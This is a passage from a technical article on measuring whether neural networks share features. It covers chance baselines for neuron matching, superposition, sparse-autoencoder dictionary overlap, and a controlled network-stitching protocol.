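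A count of matched units needs a baseline for chance, or null model, just as the best permutation does. Chance correlations over m independent inputs have a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so the best of n unrelated candidates for a unit correlates with it at about

`√(2 ln n / m)`

For n = 512, the square root of 2 ln n is 3.53, so the best match is about 0.35 with 100 inputs and 0.035 with 10,000. The formula slightly overestimates the match for finite n (the exact average with 100 inputs is closer to 0.30), but it gives the right scale.

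This null model is lenient because it treats the units as independent noise. Real units respond to the same images, so two unrelated units may both be more active on bright images. Shuffling the images for one network is also lenient, because it removes these common influences along with any real match. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a stricter test because it preserves the common influences.

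Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used another strict baseline. They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations, using 100 million tokens so that chance correlations from limited sampling were well below 0.001. They took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons. The rotation preserves everything a linear decoder could extract from the layer but mixes the individual neurons together. By this standard, only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. The rest may still carry content that the models share but spread differently over their neurons.

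### How superposition hides common features

One reason for such a spread is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few features are active at a time. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that two networks with exactly the same features can get a low matching score because they combine those features differently in their neurons.

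Suppose one network has a neuron for a single feature, and the closest neuron in the other network mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, it is 1/√n. If the first network's neuron instead mixes features 1 and 2 equally, and the second's mixes features 2 and 3 equally, the correlation is 0.5.

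An affine map can undo a rotation between two networks' activations, but not always a difference in how the networks superpose features. Suppose two networks each use two neurons to represent three features, only one of which is active at a time.

| Active feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| round | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| striped | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both networks distinguish all three features. Both produce (0, 0) when no feature is active, so an exact affine map from A to B would have no constant term. A's vector for striped is the sum of its vectors for red and round, so a map that is right for red and round must send it to (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). B's vector for striped is (0, 1), so no affine map reproduces B's activations exactly. A decoder that identifies the one active feature could still translate between the networks perfectly. Direct matching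 can therefore also underestimate what two networks have in common.

Longon and colleagues tested this on small networks that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different random starts combined the features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features, and matched the autoencoders' latents (their internal units) instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features. With 8 neurons it fell, perhaps because the two networks kept different features.

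Autoencoders have more units than the original layer, and fewer of them are active at a time. These differences alone could raise a matching score, so Longon and colleagues compared the result with that of autoencoders with random weights. They also report higher scores for deep layers of separately trained ImageNet classifiers.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

This remedy assumes that a sparse autoencoder finds the features the network uses. In the small networks, Longon and colleagues knew how many features there were and gave the autoencoder that many latents. Nobody knows the number for a real language model, and the features the autoencoder finds depend considerably on its random initialization.

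In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Only 42% of latents had the same partner in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which was the test for counting a latent as shared.

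Chance cannot explain these matches. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so by the same formula the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about √(2 ln 32,768 / 768), or 0.16, far below the threshold of 0.7. Many of the unmatched latents also had clear interpretations. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others.

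The 42% figure measures the overlap between two dictionaries for one network, so it is better used as a baseline than as an estimate of how many features two networks share. If two descriptions of the same layer overlap by only 42%, an overlap of 42% between descriptions of two different networks would be no evidence that the networks differ. The baseline depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% overlap for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, but more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder.

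### Controls in an audited protocol

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) set out a procedure for checking whether differences between aligned networks are real. They trained five networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, until the activations for each class had almost collapsed to a point. The networks' last layers then had very similar geometry. For each pair, they used direct matching to fit a rotation between the last hidden layers, then used that rotation as the stitching layer to run one network's classifier on the other's activations.

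The stitched classifier's scores differed from those of the intact sender by 12% to 20%. To test whether these remaining differences were characteristic of the receiver, each stitched network was summarised by its average scores for images of each class. This was done once with 1,000 images, to make a template, and again with 1,000 different images. In all 20 combinations of sender and receiver, the second summary was closest to the template with the same receiver.

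Their controls address several ways in which such a result could be an artefact:

- **Separate data.** They used different images to fit the rotation, build the templates and test them.
- **Undetermined directions.** The activations spanned only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions in the networks they checked, so the data did not determine the rotation elsewhere. Randomly changing it in those directions had essentially no effect on the scores.
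- **Leakage.** Before comparing summaries, they subtracted an average to remove what all the receivers had in common with a given sender. An early version computed this average partly from the summary under test. After they corrected the error, the smallest margin of a correct identification fell only from 0.884 to 0.862.
- **An exact permutation test.** They relabelled the five networks in all 120 possible ways. Only the true labelling matched every pair, which gives p = 1/120, or 0.0083. Five networks cannot give a lower value.
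- **An accuracy baseline.** When they replaced the summaries with the accuracy for each class, identification fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four candidates.

The identification is less demanding than it sounds because the template and the test summary come from the same stitched network. They should match whenever different receivers give consistently different scores, for whatever reason. The result shows that alignment did not make the networks interchangeable, but not whether they used different features. Truong and Phan also caution that they did not test whether a network's characteristic scores can be transplanted into another network or would survive further training there.

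Most of these controls would also work for permutation alignment. For example, units that stay silent on all the images used for matching correspond to undetermined directions, because the data do not determine which units they should be matched with. Randomly reordering those units and measuring the barrier again on new images would show how much of a merge depends on arbitrary choices.
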